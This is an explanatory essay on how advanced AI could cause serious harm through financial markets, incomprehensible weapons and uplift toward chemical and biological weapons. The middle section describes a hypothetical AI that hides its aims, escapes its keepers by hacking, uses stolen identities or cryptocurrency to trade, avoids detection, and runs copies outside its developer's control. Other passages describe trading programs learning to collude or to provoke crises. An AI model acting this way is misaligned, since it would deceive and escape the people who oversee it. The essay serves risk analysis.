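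Hindsight could still have influenced the design. *Real Time ML* (2024) points out that, before researchers published the finding in the mid-2000s, investors could hardly have known that growth in a company's assets helps to predict its share price. Anyone who now chooses variables for a test that starts in 1990 knows which ones later proved useful. The model also uses random forests, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in their usual form in 2001, well after the test begins. The concern about variables has limited force here, because the model relied mostly on simple facts that every manager knew in 1990, such as a company's size and how much its shares were traded. DeHaan's team also spent a year looking for mistakes, but the 2023 study of mutual funds shows that it may take outsiders with access to the code to find one.

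Even if every figure is correct, the study does not show that such profits are available now. DeHaan calls it a thought experiment about what managers missed because analysing public information was expensive. None of the AI's rivals had the same tool. DeHaan told McKenna (2025) in *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager* that "the game changes" once everybody starts using it. Koijen and Levy give the same warning about language models in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*.

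Mutual fund managers are also a low standard for superhuman trading, since most of them do worse than an index fund. When deHaan's team let the AI choose whole portfolios, the AI put an average of 42% of the money into index funds. Part of its success therefore came from avoiding the managers' bad choices, which any investor can do cheaply with an index fund. The best human traders of the same decades, such as those at Renaissance, were already using computers to find patterns in public data.

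### Prediction markets

Prediction markets should suit AI better than stock markets do, because the price of a contract is a probability and several AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. To make money, however, their forecasts still have to be more accurate than the market price.

In 2025, the hedge fund Bridgewater compared market prices with the forecasts of its AIA Forecaster, a system built on language models. Bridgewater reported that the system was less accurate than the prices of heavily traded contracts, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. This can happen when the system and the market make different mistakes. For example, if prices are typically wrong by 6 percentage points and the AI by 8, and their errors are unrelated, an average that gives the price a weight of 64% and the AI 36% will typically be wrong by 4.8 points.

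An AI system can therefore forecast less accurately than the market and still have useful information. A trader could bet a little when the AI disagrees with the price, without assuming that the AI is right. Whether this is profitable depends on fees and on how much other people are willing to bet at that price.

An August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench found no AI system that demonstrably improved on the market prices it had been shown, after correcting for the number of systems tested. The correction is necessary because if 100 systems were exactly as good as the price, about five would still appear to differ from it by luck at the usual 5% threshold. A common correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05% for 100 systems. A test this strict can easily miss a small advantage, so the analysis does not rule one out.

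Some people nonetheless report large profits. A developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, says he turned $35 into about $1.94 million on Kalshi, a US exchange for prediction contracts. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, has claimed gains from trading. Both results are self-reported, and both companies benefit from a reputation for good forecasts.

The developer's money grew by a factor of about 55,000, which is almost 16 doublings. Someone who stakes everything on a fair coin 16 times has one chance in 65,536 of winning every time, so a single success of this size could be luck if enough people tried. Luck is a much less likely explanation if he made hundreds of separate bets and won steadily. A full trading record would show whether he did.

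The developer says his success could not be repeated at scale. If his money grew by the same factor again, he would have more than $100 billion, and other Kalshi traders would have to lose it. A large account soon runs out of people to bet against, which is an extreme case of the capacity problem.

### Would a successful system stay secret?

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, follows public AI trading programs and has not found one with a lasting advantage. But he thinks that when such programs begin to work, "you will not hear about it for a while", because trading on a successful method pays better than publishing it. For decades, Renaissance has traded on its methods rather than publish them.

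The public contests also handicap the models. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, points out that the models lack the private research and fast trading systems of a leading hedge fund, and he expects they would do better inside one. If they did, it would be hard to tell how much of the profit came from the AI.

Before 2017, US hedge funds that publicly described AI as part of their trading method earned about half a percentage point a month more than other funds, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*. But the statistical evidence for a lasting advantage is weak, and a fund that used AI without saying so would count as a fund without AI.

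Secrecy can explain why nobody has seen a superhuman AI trader, but it is not evidence that one exists. Large profits would also be harder to hide than small ones. A firm that made a few hundred million dollars a year with AI could pass for an ordinary successful trading company. If it made hundreds of billions, other investors would notice losing that money, and brokers, exchanges and tax authorities would notice the size of its trades.

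## How an advantage in finance could lead to wider harm

Trading profits can do harm outside the market only when someone spends them. An AI system with aims of its own might spend them on computers and human helpers, and the owner of a private forecasting system might spend them on political influence. Markets can also do damage even when no trader is especially skilled, because automated programs can drive prices down together.

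### An AI system that trades for itself

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI system that raises money for its own purposes. The system has learned to improve itself, and it hides its aims while it prepares to act on them. It may persuade its keepers to connect it to the internet, or it may escape by hacking. It then earns money, legally or illegally, to buy computing power, data and other resources. Like Russell, Bostrom thinks a system could seek resources whatever its final aim.

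Bostrom lists earning money as one of six abilities that would make an AI system powerful, along with improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking and inventing technology. He does not claim that brilliant trading alone would be enough. A system that could only earn money would run into several obstacles.

An AI trying to profit from trading would need starting capital. Turning $1,000 into $1 billion takes 34 years at a return of 50% a year. At 1% per trading day it takes about five and a half years, but a strategy that works for a small account usually reaches the limit of how much money it can trade profitably long before the account reaches $1 billion.

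The system would also need an account. Banks and brokers have to check their customers' identities, and the law treats a program as property, not as a customer. The system could steal an identity, find a person to act as director of a company, or use cryptocurrency, which can be held without an identity check. It would then have to avoid attention, because exchanges record orders, banks report suspicious payments, and both are more likely to notice larger sums.

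Even a system that overcame all this would have wealth rather than control. Money is useful only while sellers accept it and governments let its owner spend it. In 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, even though Russia has nuclear weapons. Freezing an AI system's brokerage account would be far easier.

Even a modest trading profit may be enough to lead to wider harm. If renting an advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour, $1 million pays for about 38 chips for a year. That is far too few to train a leading model, but it could keep copies of an existing one running outside its developer's control. Few brokers would find a profit of that size unusual.

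The system could also act through a willing owner, who would supply the starting capital, pass the identity checks and sign the contracts. The owner might share the system's aims or, more likely, believe that it was working for him. He could stop it at any time, but he might be reluctant to switch off a program that was making him rich and might gradually let it decide how to spend the profits too.

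These replies make it quite plausible that an AI system could get money, but they also make superhuman trading less important. A system that needs only a million dollars could get it through fraud, theft or ordinary paid work, and AI already raises money for charity better than professional fundraisers do. Exceptional trading skill would matter most for much larger sums, which are also the hardest to earn and hide. Trading could therefore help pay for a catastrophe, but the system or its owner would still need some other means of causing one.

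### A company or state with better forecasts

A recent hedge fund shows how much money an investor can make from a good forecast, and how quickly they can lose it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, launched Situational Awareness in 2024 to bet that AI would need enormous numbers of chips and data centres. IBTimes UK's *The Hidden Reason Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Fund Was Forced To Unwind* reports a return of 439% through June 2026 and puts the money under management at between $20 billion and $45 billion.

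The fund had borrowed heavily to make these bets. When AI shares fell in July, its banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell much of its portfolio to Citadel, a larger investment firm. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). An investor with $100 in the fund in January would have had $539 in June and about $189 in September.

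Aschenbrenner's forecast may still turn out to be right, but his fund, like Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs, could not afford to wait the way a rich company or state using its own money could.

Competition would probably erode an advantage that came from a better general-purpose model. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that openly available models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced private ones. Rivals can also hire a firm's staff or study its trades. An advantage built on exclusive data and secret methods could last much longer, as the Medallion fund's has.

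But a firm could keep its fortune after losing its advantage. If it made $12 billion a year for five years, it would still have $60 billion when its competitors caught up. For comparison, all the candidates, parties and outside groups in the 2024 US federal elections spent roughly $15 billion in total. Spending more doesn't reliably win elections, but $60 billion could pay for lobbyists, newspapers and research institutes for decades.

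A firm that used AI to beat the markets would still be small next to a large state. Even the optimistic figure of $93 billion a year, for a system that could predict 1% price moves in a thousand shares, is little more than 1% of US federal spending. Governments can also tax a firm, break it up or seize its assets, unless the firm has gained control over them.

A state with a private forecasting system might benefit from it without trading. If it could foresee when a rival would back down in a crisis, it could use that knowledge in negotiations. The knowledge would not show up in market prices, and the market's capacity to absorb trades would not limit how often the state could use it. This advantage could be more dangerous than a trading profit, but it depends on AI becoming much better than people at geopolitical forecasting, which has not happened yet.

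Concentrated wealth could slowly become lasting political control. Of the ways finance could lead to serious harm, this comes closest to being catastrophic by itself. But it would probably take years, and the owner of the wealth would need political skill and allies as well as good forecasts.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves took no position on the findings.

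The staff traced the crash to one large order. A trader wanted to protect an investment against falling prices by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 index and were worth about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished within 20 minutes.

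The rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, who hold contracts only briefly, and they soon began reselling the contracts to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 9,000 in the next. If the volume then doubled because traders were reselling the same contracts, it would sell 18,000, even though there were no new buyers.

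An automatic five-second pause in E-mini trading stopped the fall, and prices began to recover. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that automation helped end the crash as well as cause it, since people could not have reacted in time.

None of the programs involved had superhuman judgement. The one that started the crash did simple arithmetic very fast, following an instruction that probably seemed sensible to the person who gave it.

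### Many systems making the same mistake

Regulators worry that AI traders will react to bad news the same way and all sell at once. Breeden warned that this could amplify volatility in a crisis. She also said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, so the danger is largely in the future.

Using many different AI systems helps less than one might expect if their errors are similar. Suppose each of n systems typically misjudges a price by σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

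σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

A thousand systems together have an error of about 3% of σ if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but if ρ is 0.25, the error never falls below half of σ, however many systems there are.

More capable models may share more of their errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compared pairs of language models in a simulated market and found that models with greater general ability were more alike in the behavior that did not help to correct prices. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference (p = 0.39 or 0.28, depending on how the study measured ability). If this also holds in real markets, a regulator could not solve the problem by requiring firms to buy their AI from different suppliers.

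There is also evidence that AI traders could make markets calmer. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports experiments in which language models gave more weight than people did to what an asset was really worth, and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders create. But their strategies varied less than people's, so a market of such traders might be steadier on most days and still crash if they all made the same mistake.

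There is little evidence from real markets. In a 2024 article, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) noted that several AI-driven funds traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. It saw this as a possible sign of herd-like selling, but human investors also traded unusually heavily that month. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, found no studies of how large numbers of them affect a market.

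Central banks are trying to fill this gap. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced a simulation in which language models act as portfolio managers. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, its partners in the project, want to learn which features of AI traders lead to herding. Breeden has also raised the possibility of a "kill switch" that would stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

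### Programs that learn to collude

AI traders can also harm other investors by learning not to compete. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several trading programs had private information about an asset's value. The programs learned to make higher profits than they would have made by competing, although they never communicated and nobody told them to cooperate.

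An example shows why traders can make more money by buying fewer shares. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy together raises the price by 1 cent, and both pay the final price.

| What the traders do | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back and buy 3,000 shares | 6 cents | $180 each |
| One buys 3,000 and the other 4,500 | 7.5 cents | $135 and $202.50 |
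| Both compete and buy 4,000 | 8 cents | $160 each |

Both traders do better by holding back than by competing, but each can earn an extra $22.50 by cheating once. If the other trader responds by competing for the next two rounds, that costs the cheat $40, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. The traders don't have to talk to each other for this to work, because they can tell from an unexpectedly large price rise that somebody has cheated.

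Dou and colleagues found that their programs learned such a strategy when there was little random trading and many other investors ignored information about the asset's value. With more random trading, a price rise is no longer a clear sign of cheating, but the programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck may stop placing large orders and never discover that they are profitable on average.

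In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown argued that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means having a secret agreement, and these programs have none. The distinction matters in law, because prosecutors usually have to prove an agreement, but it doesn't change how much money other investors lose.

It is less clear that real trading programs would collude this way. As Yang (2025) noted in slides discussing the study, the simulated traders used Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error, and played the same trading game repeatedly. In a real market, a newcomer could trade more aggressively and take some of the colluding traders' profit. Even if collusion became common, it would mainly make prices less accurate and raise costs for other investors, which is far from catastrophic.

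### Moving prices and causing events

A trader can also profit by changing the price instead of predicting it. One illegal method is spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept them, so that others see demand that doesn't exist. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty to spoofing in the E-mini market. US authorities said his orders contributed to the flash crash, although economists disagree about how much.

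An AI system might learn to manipulate prices without anyone asking it to. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that trading models could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. This would be misalignment, since the developer wanted lawful profits but trained the system only to make money. The Bank did not report that any system had done this.

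Causing an event to profit from it is more dangerous than predicting it. In 2017 a man in Germany bought options that would pay out if shares in the football club Borussia Dortmund fell, and then set off bombs beside the team's bus. He did not need to be good at forecasting, because he was trying to cause the fall himself. An AI system with the right skills could bet against a company and then break into its computers.

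Someone who causes an attack to profit from betting on it avoids the limits on forecasting. But there are still only so many people to bet against, and investigators can look for unusually large bets placed just before an attack. The attack also requires hacking or violence, which a system that is superhuman only at trading could not carry out.

### How much damage a market crash could do

Recent official reports emphasize other AI dangers more than AI traders. Regulation Tomorrow reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, wrote to G20 governments in August 2026 about heavy borrowing in financial markets and the risks of advanced AI models. In October, the IMF named a fall in AI shares, higher government borrowing costs and a major cyberattack as possible causes of a crisis, according to The Business Times. Breeden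 said cyberattacks were her most immediate concern.

Borrowing could turn any of these into a larger crisis by forcing funds to sell as prices fall. Hedge funds' positions in shares, together with borrowing to buy shares, have grown since 2024 from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' annual output, according to Realtid's account of the IMF report. The IMF cited Situational Awareness as an example of the risk.

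A crash caused by automated trading is probably the most likely of these harms, since one has already happened. It is also the easiest to interrupt, because exchanges can pause trading or close, as the New York Stock Exchange did for about four months in 1914. A fall in share prices leaves factories, farms and power stations intact, and central banks can lend to banks that run short of cash.

A long depression could cause great suffering and weaken governments. The depression of the 1930s helped the Nazis gain power in Germany, but only in combination with political conditions that the stock market had not created. A cyberattack that stopped payments for weeks could do more direct damage than a crash, because people would be unable to buy food even if the shops had plenty.

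## What it means for people not to understand a weapon

The 2014 warning's other example was "weapons we cannot even understand", a phrase that could describe four different situations.

People may not know how a machine found a design, but this alone does little harm. If a program produced an odd but effective missile fin, engineers could still study it with ordinary aerodynamics. The danger is that a government can't estimate what a rival will find next if it can't tell how the rival found one design.

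People may be unable to explain why a weapon works, even though it demonstrably does. Such a weapon has an opaque design. Armies have used opaque weapons for most of history. Chinese soldiers used gunpowder about a thousand years ago, but chemists did not explain burning until the late eighteenth century. Without an explanation, it is hard to know when a weapon will fail or how to defend against it.

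People may understand a weapon's principle but be unable to predict everything it does. The main danger then is an accident. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked one of the reactions inside it. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Finally, people may not recognise that something is a weapon. Its victims could not prepare, inspectors would not know what to look for, and a factory might make the parts without suspecting anything. If someone misuses AI to build a weapon, at least that person has to know what it is for, so a weapon that no human recognises is mainly a worry about misalignment. A misaligned AI system might persuade people to build one by describing it falsely.

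The best evidence about opaque designs comes from harmless electronics.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented at a conference in 1996. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and he used a genetic algorithm to find one instead of designing it himself. A genetic algorithm is a search that imitates evolution by keeping the better candidates and varying them at random.

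The search ran on a chip whose components a computer can reconnect by changing the chip's memory. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, whose settings took up 1,800 bits, enough for about 10^542 possible circuits. The program started with 50 random circuits. It loaded each onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. Higher-scoring circuits had more descendants, which mixed their parents' settings and added a few random changes. After 5,000 generations and two to three weeks, the program had run about 250,000 tests, and the best circuit separated the tones without visible error.

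Many people had thought this impossible. The chip had no clock to time the tones with, and each cell reacted in under 5 billionths of a second, at least 20,000 times faster than the tones repeated. The finished circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of them had no path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

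Engineers who later probed the circuit explained most of it. The circuit was inactive while the input signal was high, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the signal dropped, the output depended on how long the signal had been high. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The engineers' best guess was that a tiny stray charge built up or drained away while the signal was high. They understood how the rest of the circuit turned this small effect into a steady output. They could also show that the circuit was unlikely to fail suddenly after working for a long time, because each input cycle reset it.

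The circuit was fragile in other ways. When Thompson warmed and cooled the chip, the circuit worked perfectly only within the ten-degree range in which it had evolved. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the search needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. A weapon with similar flaws might work on the test range but fail in the desert, and its makers might not know why.

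### NASA's antenna

Linden, Hornby and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission that launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006. The program tried to minimise a score with three parts:

score = reflection × gain error × unevenness

Reflection measures how much of the signal bounces back towards the transmitter instead of leaving the antenna. Gain error measures how far the signal falls short of the required strength in each direction. Unevenness matters because the satellites spin, so the signal should be about equally strong all the way round.

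The program evaluated candidates in a simulator. The team then built the winner and confirmed in a test chamber that it met NASA's requirements. Linden and colleagues also compared evolved antennas with a conventional one on a mock-up of the spacecraft, which carries two antennas. Efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each kind, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The evolved antennas did much better than one contractor's design, but this doesn't prove that no engineer could have matched them.

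The antenna looks like a carelessly bent piece of wire, and nobody can give a simple reason for each bend. But the simulator uses the same physics that applies to every other antenna, and an engineer can find out what a particular bend does by straightening it in the simulator. People can therefore predict how this antenna will behave much better than they could with Thompson's circuit, even though both came from a blind search.

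### The Princeton chips

In December 2024, a team from Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras reported in *Nature Communications* that it had used AI to design parts for wireless chips. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary of the study, explains that the team trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to predict how a pattern of up to 25 × 25 pixels would scatter and radiate radio waves. An evolutionary search then started with 4,000 random patterns, selected those whose predicted behaviour came closest to the target, and altered them to produce the next 4,000. This process could design a chip 0.3 millimetres across in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

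The team manufactured a handful of the designs and found that they performed much as predicted. These chips also outperformed existing designs, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. However, many of the algorithm's other designs did not work, and Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, said the method still needed human designers to correct its mistakes.

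The headline quotes Sengupta, and it is easy to read too much into the quotation. Engineers usually assemble such chips from familiar parts with known functions. The AI's patterns have no such parts, so nobody can say what a particular section is for. But the team made the AI's training examples with ordinary electromagnetic software, so known physics describes the patterns too. Live Science adds that engineers often can't fully follow what happens inside human-designed chips of this kind either.

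Similar results have followed. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) notes that the Princeton designs used a single layer of metal, while a modern chip can have two dozen. The newer method uses several layers and no neural network. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reports AI-designed parts for chips that work with light, some up to 500 times smaller than conventional ones. These results show that some engineering designs can still be improved considerably. But an opaque design isn't evidence of great intelligence, since Thompson's search ran on a desktop PC in the 1990s.

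In all these cases, the engineers knew what the device was for because they had specified its function before the search began. An unrecognised weapon would differ because people would not know that it was a weapon.

### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A novice playing a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but can be sure it won't knock over the board, so the program is uncontainable only within the game.

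"Strong cognitive uncontainability" goes further. The agent uses facts that people don't know, so they couldn't see in advance why its plan would work even if they were shown it. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand a plan to run cold river water over surfaces in the house. But even a clever person who studied a sketch of an air conditioner would think it pointless, because it relies on facts about heat that nobody then knew, such as that a gas gets hotter when a pump compresses it and colder when it expands.

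The machine that drew the sketch would also need a source for those facts. New facts about nature usually come from experiments, so a system that could only reason would have to work from facts people already have. Those might be enough if nobody had yet put them together. Physicists now have well-tested theories of ordinary matter, which the eleventh century lacked, so a weapon seems unlikely to depend on an unknown law of nature. But people can know the laws without knowing everything that follows from them. Thompson's circuit, for example, obeyed familiar physics and still puzzled the people who took it apart.

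Yudkowsky adds that an AI system can surprise people without being more capable than they are, by searching among possibilities that humans find hard to handle. Thompson's genetic algorithm fits that description well. Surprising designs are therefore weak evidence that a machine has reached the strong form, in which people would not see the point of a plan even when shown it.

The example also depends on the machine being switched off. Once it was running, anyone in the eleventh century could feel the cold air and know what the machine did. People would probably recognise a weapon just as quickly after its first use, so it could take them completely by surprise only once. A single surprise could still be enough if the first use did enough damage.

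### Checking a design is easier than finding it

Checking an answer can take far less effort than finding it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check them with a single multiplication. If weapons were similar, people could let a machine search for designs and still check every one it produced.

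This works well for checking whether a device does its job. It is much harder to check that a device never does anything else. Suppose a hidden fault has a probability p of showing up in any one test. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

p = 3/n

After 300 tests without a fault, one can be fairly confident only that the chance of a fault in any one test is below 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million fault-free tests, and even then the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Hinchman and colleagues (2012), quoted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), wrote that testing every state and input of complex autonomous systems is becoming impossible.

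Easy checking helps an attacker more than an inspector. The attacker mainly needs to know that the weapon works, which a few trials may show, while the inspector has to rule out every harmful use of a design that may come with an innocent explanation.

People can also learn from a working example. The engineers who studied Thompson's circuit disabled cells, changed the temperature and compared the circuit with its evolutionary ancestors. A country under attack could study a captured weapon in the same way, and might copy or block it without fully understanding it, much as gunpowder spread to Europe long before anyone understood its chemistry. Such study would probably keep a new weapon from staying incomprehensible for decades, but it is much less likely to produce a defence within days, because it takes time and an intact specimen.

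### Building, testing and using the weapon

Many weapon designs that look good on a screen are impractical to manufacture. NASA's team had trouble making its early, branching antennas precisely enough, so it limited later searches to unbranched wires. The failed designs from the Princeton project also show why a designer can't simply trust a program's output.

One reply is that the people who make a weapon don't have to understand it. A factory can follow a drawing, and different factories can make different parts. Simulation can also replace many tests. Linden and colleagues expect evolutionary design to be useful wherever software can evaluate candidates quickly and accurately enough. Their program could simulate millions of antennas without anyone building them.

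But simulation helps only if the software includes the relevant physics, as it did for NASA's antenna. The software that later engineers used did not reproduce the behaviour of Thompson's circuit, so a search using it would probably have missed the circuit. This makes it harder to design a weapon in secret. If existing software can predict what the weapon will do, other experts who get hold of the design can find out too. Otherwise, the designer has to test real prototypes, which is harder to keep secret.

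Armies also have a reason to avoid weapons whose effects they can't predict, as British troops learned in 1915 when the wind blew their own chlorine back at them. That risk probably restrains a government that wants to capture a city intact or avoid a wider war. It would be less likely to restrain someone who was about to lose a war or wanted to kill as many people as possible. A misaligned AI system might have no reason to care about human casualties.

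To be cautious, people also have to know that the weapon is unpredictable. The designers of the 1954 bomb thought they had calculated its force, so they went ahead. An opaque weapon that had passed every test could give people the same false confidence.

### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

People who write about AI risk often give molecular nanotechnology as an example of an unfamiliar weapon. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would build objects by placing reactive molecules exactly where needed. Whoever had such machines could make almost anything, including weapons, cheaply and in enormous numbers. Drexler also warned that assemblers might copy themselves out of control and consume living things, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

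The idea depends on a vast number of machines. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. One machine that placed a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble that gram. If the machine could build a copy of itself, and each copy could do the same, 60 doublings would produce about 10^18 machines. Together they could assemble the gram in less than a tenth of a second. This assumes that they never run short of energy or materials and make very few copying errors.

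Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that assemblers could not work. He said that a machine has to control many neighbouring atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that there is no room for so many "fingers", which would also be made of atoms. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were placing. Drexler replied that his machines would not need such fingers. He pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out reactions and build proteins in living cells, and which already bring molecules together in the right positions. Smalley answered that these work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals.

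The British physicist Richard Jones raised a different problem, which is that tiny versions of ordinary gears and shafts might jam or shake themselves apart, because heat keeps molecules in constant, violent motion and surfaces at this scale cling to each other. Cells work in these conditions because they use soft molecules that exploit the motion. Drexler thinks sufficiently stiff parts, working in a vacuum, could avoid both problems.

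In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing could become, and it called for experiments. Nobody has since built a general-purpose assembler. Living cells prove that self-copying molecular machinery is possible, but not that anyone could build machines that make nearly everything.

Drexler has moved away from free-roaming assemblers. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that fixed factories would be more efficient and that a manufacturer would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Fixed factories make an accidental grey goo less likely, but they could still produce weapons.

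Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about the strategic consequences in a series of essays on AI, including Yudkowsky's "Total Nano Domination". In "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson argued that futurists expect too much self-sufficiency from new technologies. Modern production depends on many specialised suppliers, so a small group with one remarkable machine might still need the rest of the economy.

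Nanotechnology is also a poor example of a weapon that people can't understand. Drexler explained the principle four decades ago, and scientists have argued about it in public ever since. Unlike Thompson's circuit, which worked although engineers could not fully explain it, assemblers have been explained but not built. Someone defending the example could say that nanotechnology only stands in for something nobody has thought of yet, since an unrecognisable weapon could not appear on anyone's list. That argument is logically sound, but it gives no way to estimate how likely such a weapon is.

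## How much AI helps with weapons of mass destruction

Nobody can measure how much AI helps with a weapon nobody has thought of, but biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are easier to study because people have already built them. Researchers can study an AI system's uplift, which is how much it increases a person's chance of completing a task compared with a stated baseline such as internet search. For example, a chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

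How much AI helps depends on whether the weapon is new. Someone copying a known weapon knows it has worked before, but someone designing a new one has to find out whether the idea works at all, which takes experiments and usually experts. New weapons are attractive because vaccines, detectors and export controls mostly target known ones.

In both cases, designing the weapon is only part of the work, because somebody also has to obtain materials and then produce, test and deliver it. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several people who work on biological risks cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. German chemists had discovered sarin in the 1930s, so the cult did not have to invent it. The cult had trained chemists, its own plant and plenty of money, but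 it produced and released the sarin poorly and killed far fewer people than it might have. It had also tried to make biological weapons, but those attempts are not known to have killed anyone.

A project has to succeed at every stage, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has an 80% chance of finding a workable design, a 10% chance of producing the weapon and a 50% chance of delivering it. Its overall chance is 4%. Perfect advice on design would raise that to only 5%, while perfect help with production would raise it to 40%. For known weapons, then, help with design can add little, and the important question is whether AI can help with the practical stages.

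### Toxic molecules on a computer

The best-known demonstration of AI designing weapons involved only design. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses AI to look for new medicines. Its software proposes molecules and normally rejects those it predicts will be poisonous. As an experiment, the company's researchers set it to select poisonous ones instead. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* reports that within six hours the software produced tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons.

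*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes the experiment. The list included known nerve agents that were not in the software's training examples, so its predictions had some validity. The researchers did not make any of the new molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the result as a computational proof and a wake-up call for companies that use AI to discover drugs.

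A list like this contains many mistakes, because very toxic molecules are rare and even a good predictor raises some false alarms. Suppose one molecule in 1,000 is very toxic, and the software recognises 90% of those but also wrongly picks 2% of the others. Out of a million molecules, it would pick 900 correctly and about 20,000 wrongly, so only about 4% of the molecules on its list would be very toxic. These figures are also invented, but the problem is general. To find the very toxic ones, chemists would have to make and test the candidates, at considerable risk to themselves.

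Even a molecule that is as poisonous as predicted may be impossible to make in quantity, or may break down before anyone can use it. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This objection is strong if the worry is about terrorists, who already have many toxic molecules to choose from, but weaker if it is about a state with good chemists, which might want a substance that other countries' inspectors don't know to look for.

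Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Of the roughly 300 designs the team tried, 16 became working viruses. This shows that AI can help design a working virus. But the designers were experts with a well-equipped laboratory, and they could test a bacteriophage safely by seeing whether it killed bacteria in a dish. Nobody has a similarly quick and safe test for whether a new virus would spread among people.

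### How developers draw the line

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means a model could significantly help people make known weapons, and CB-2 means it could significantly help them make new ones.

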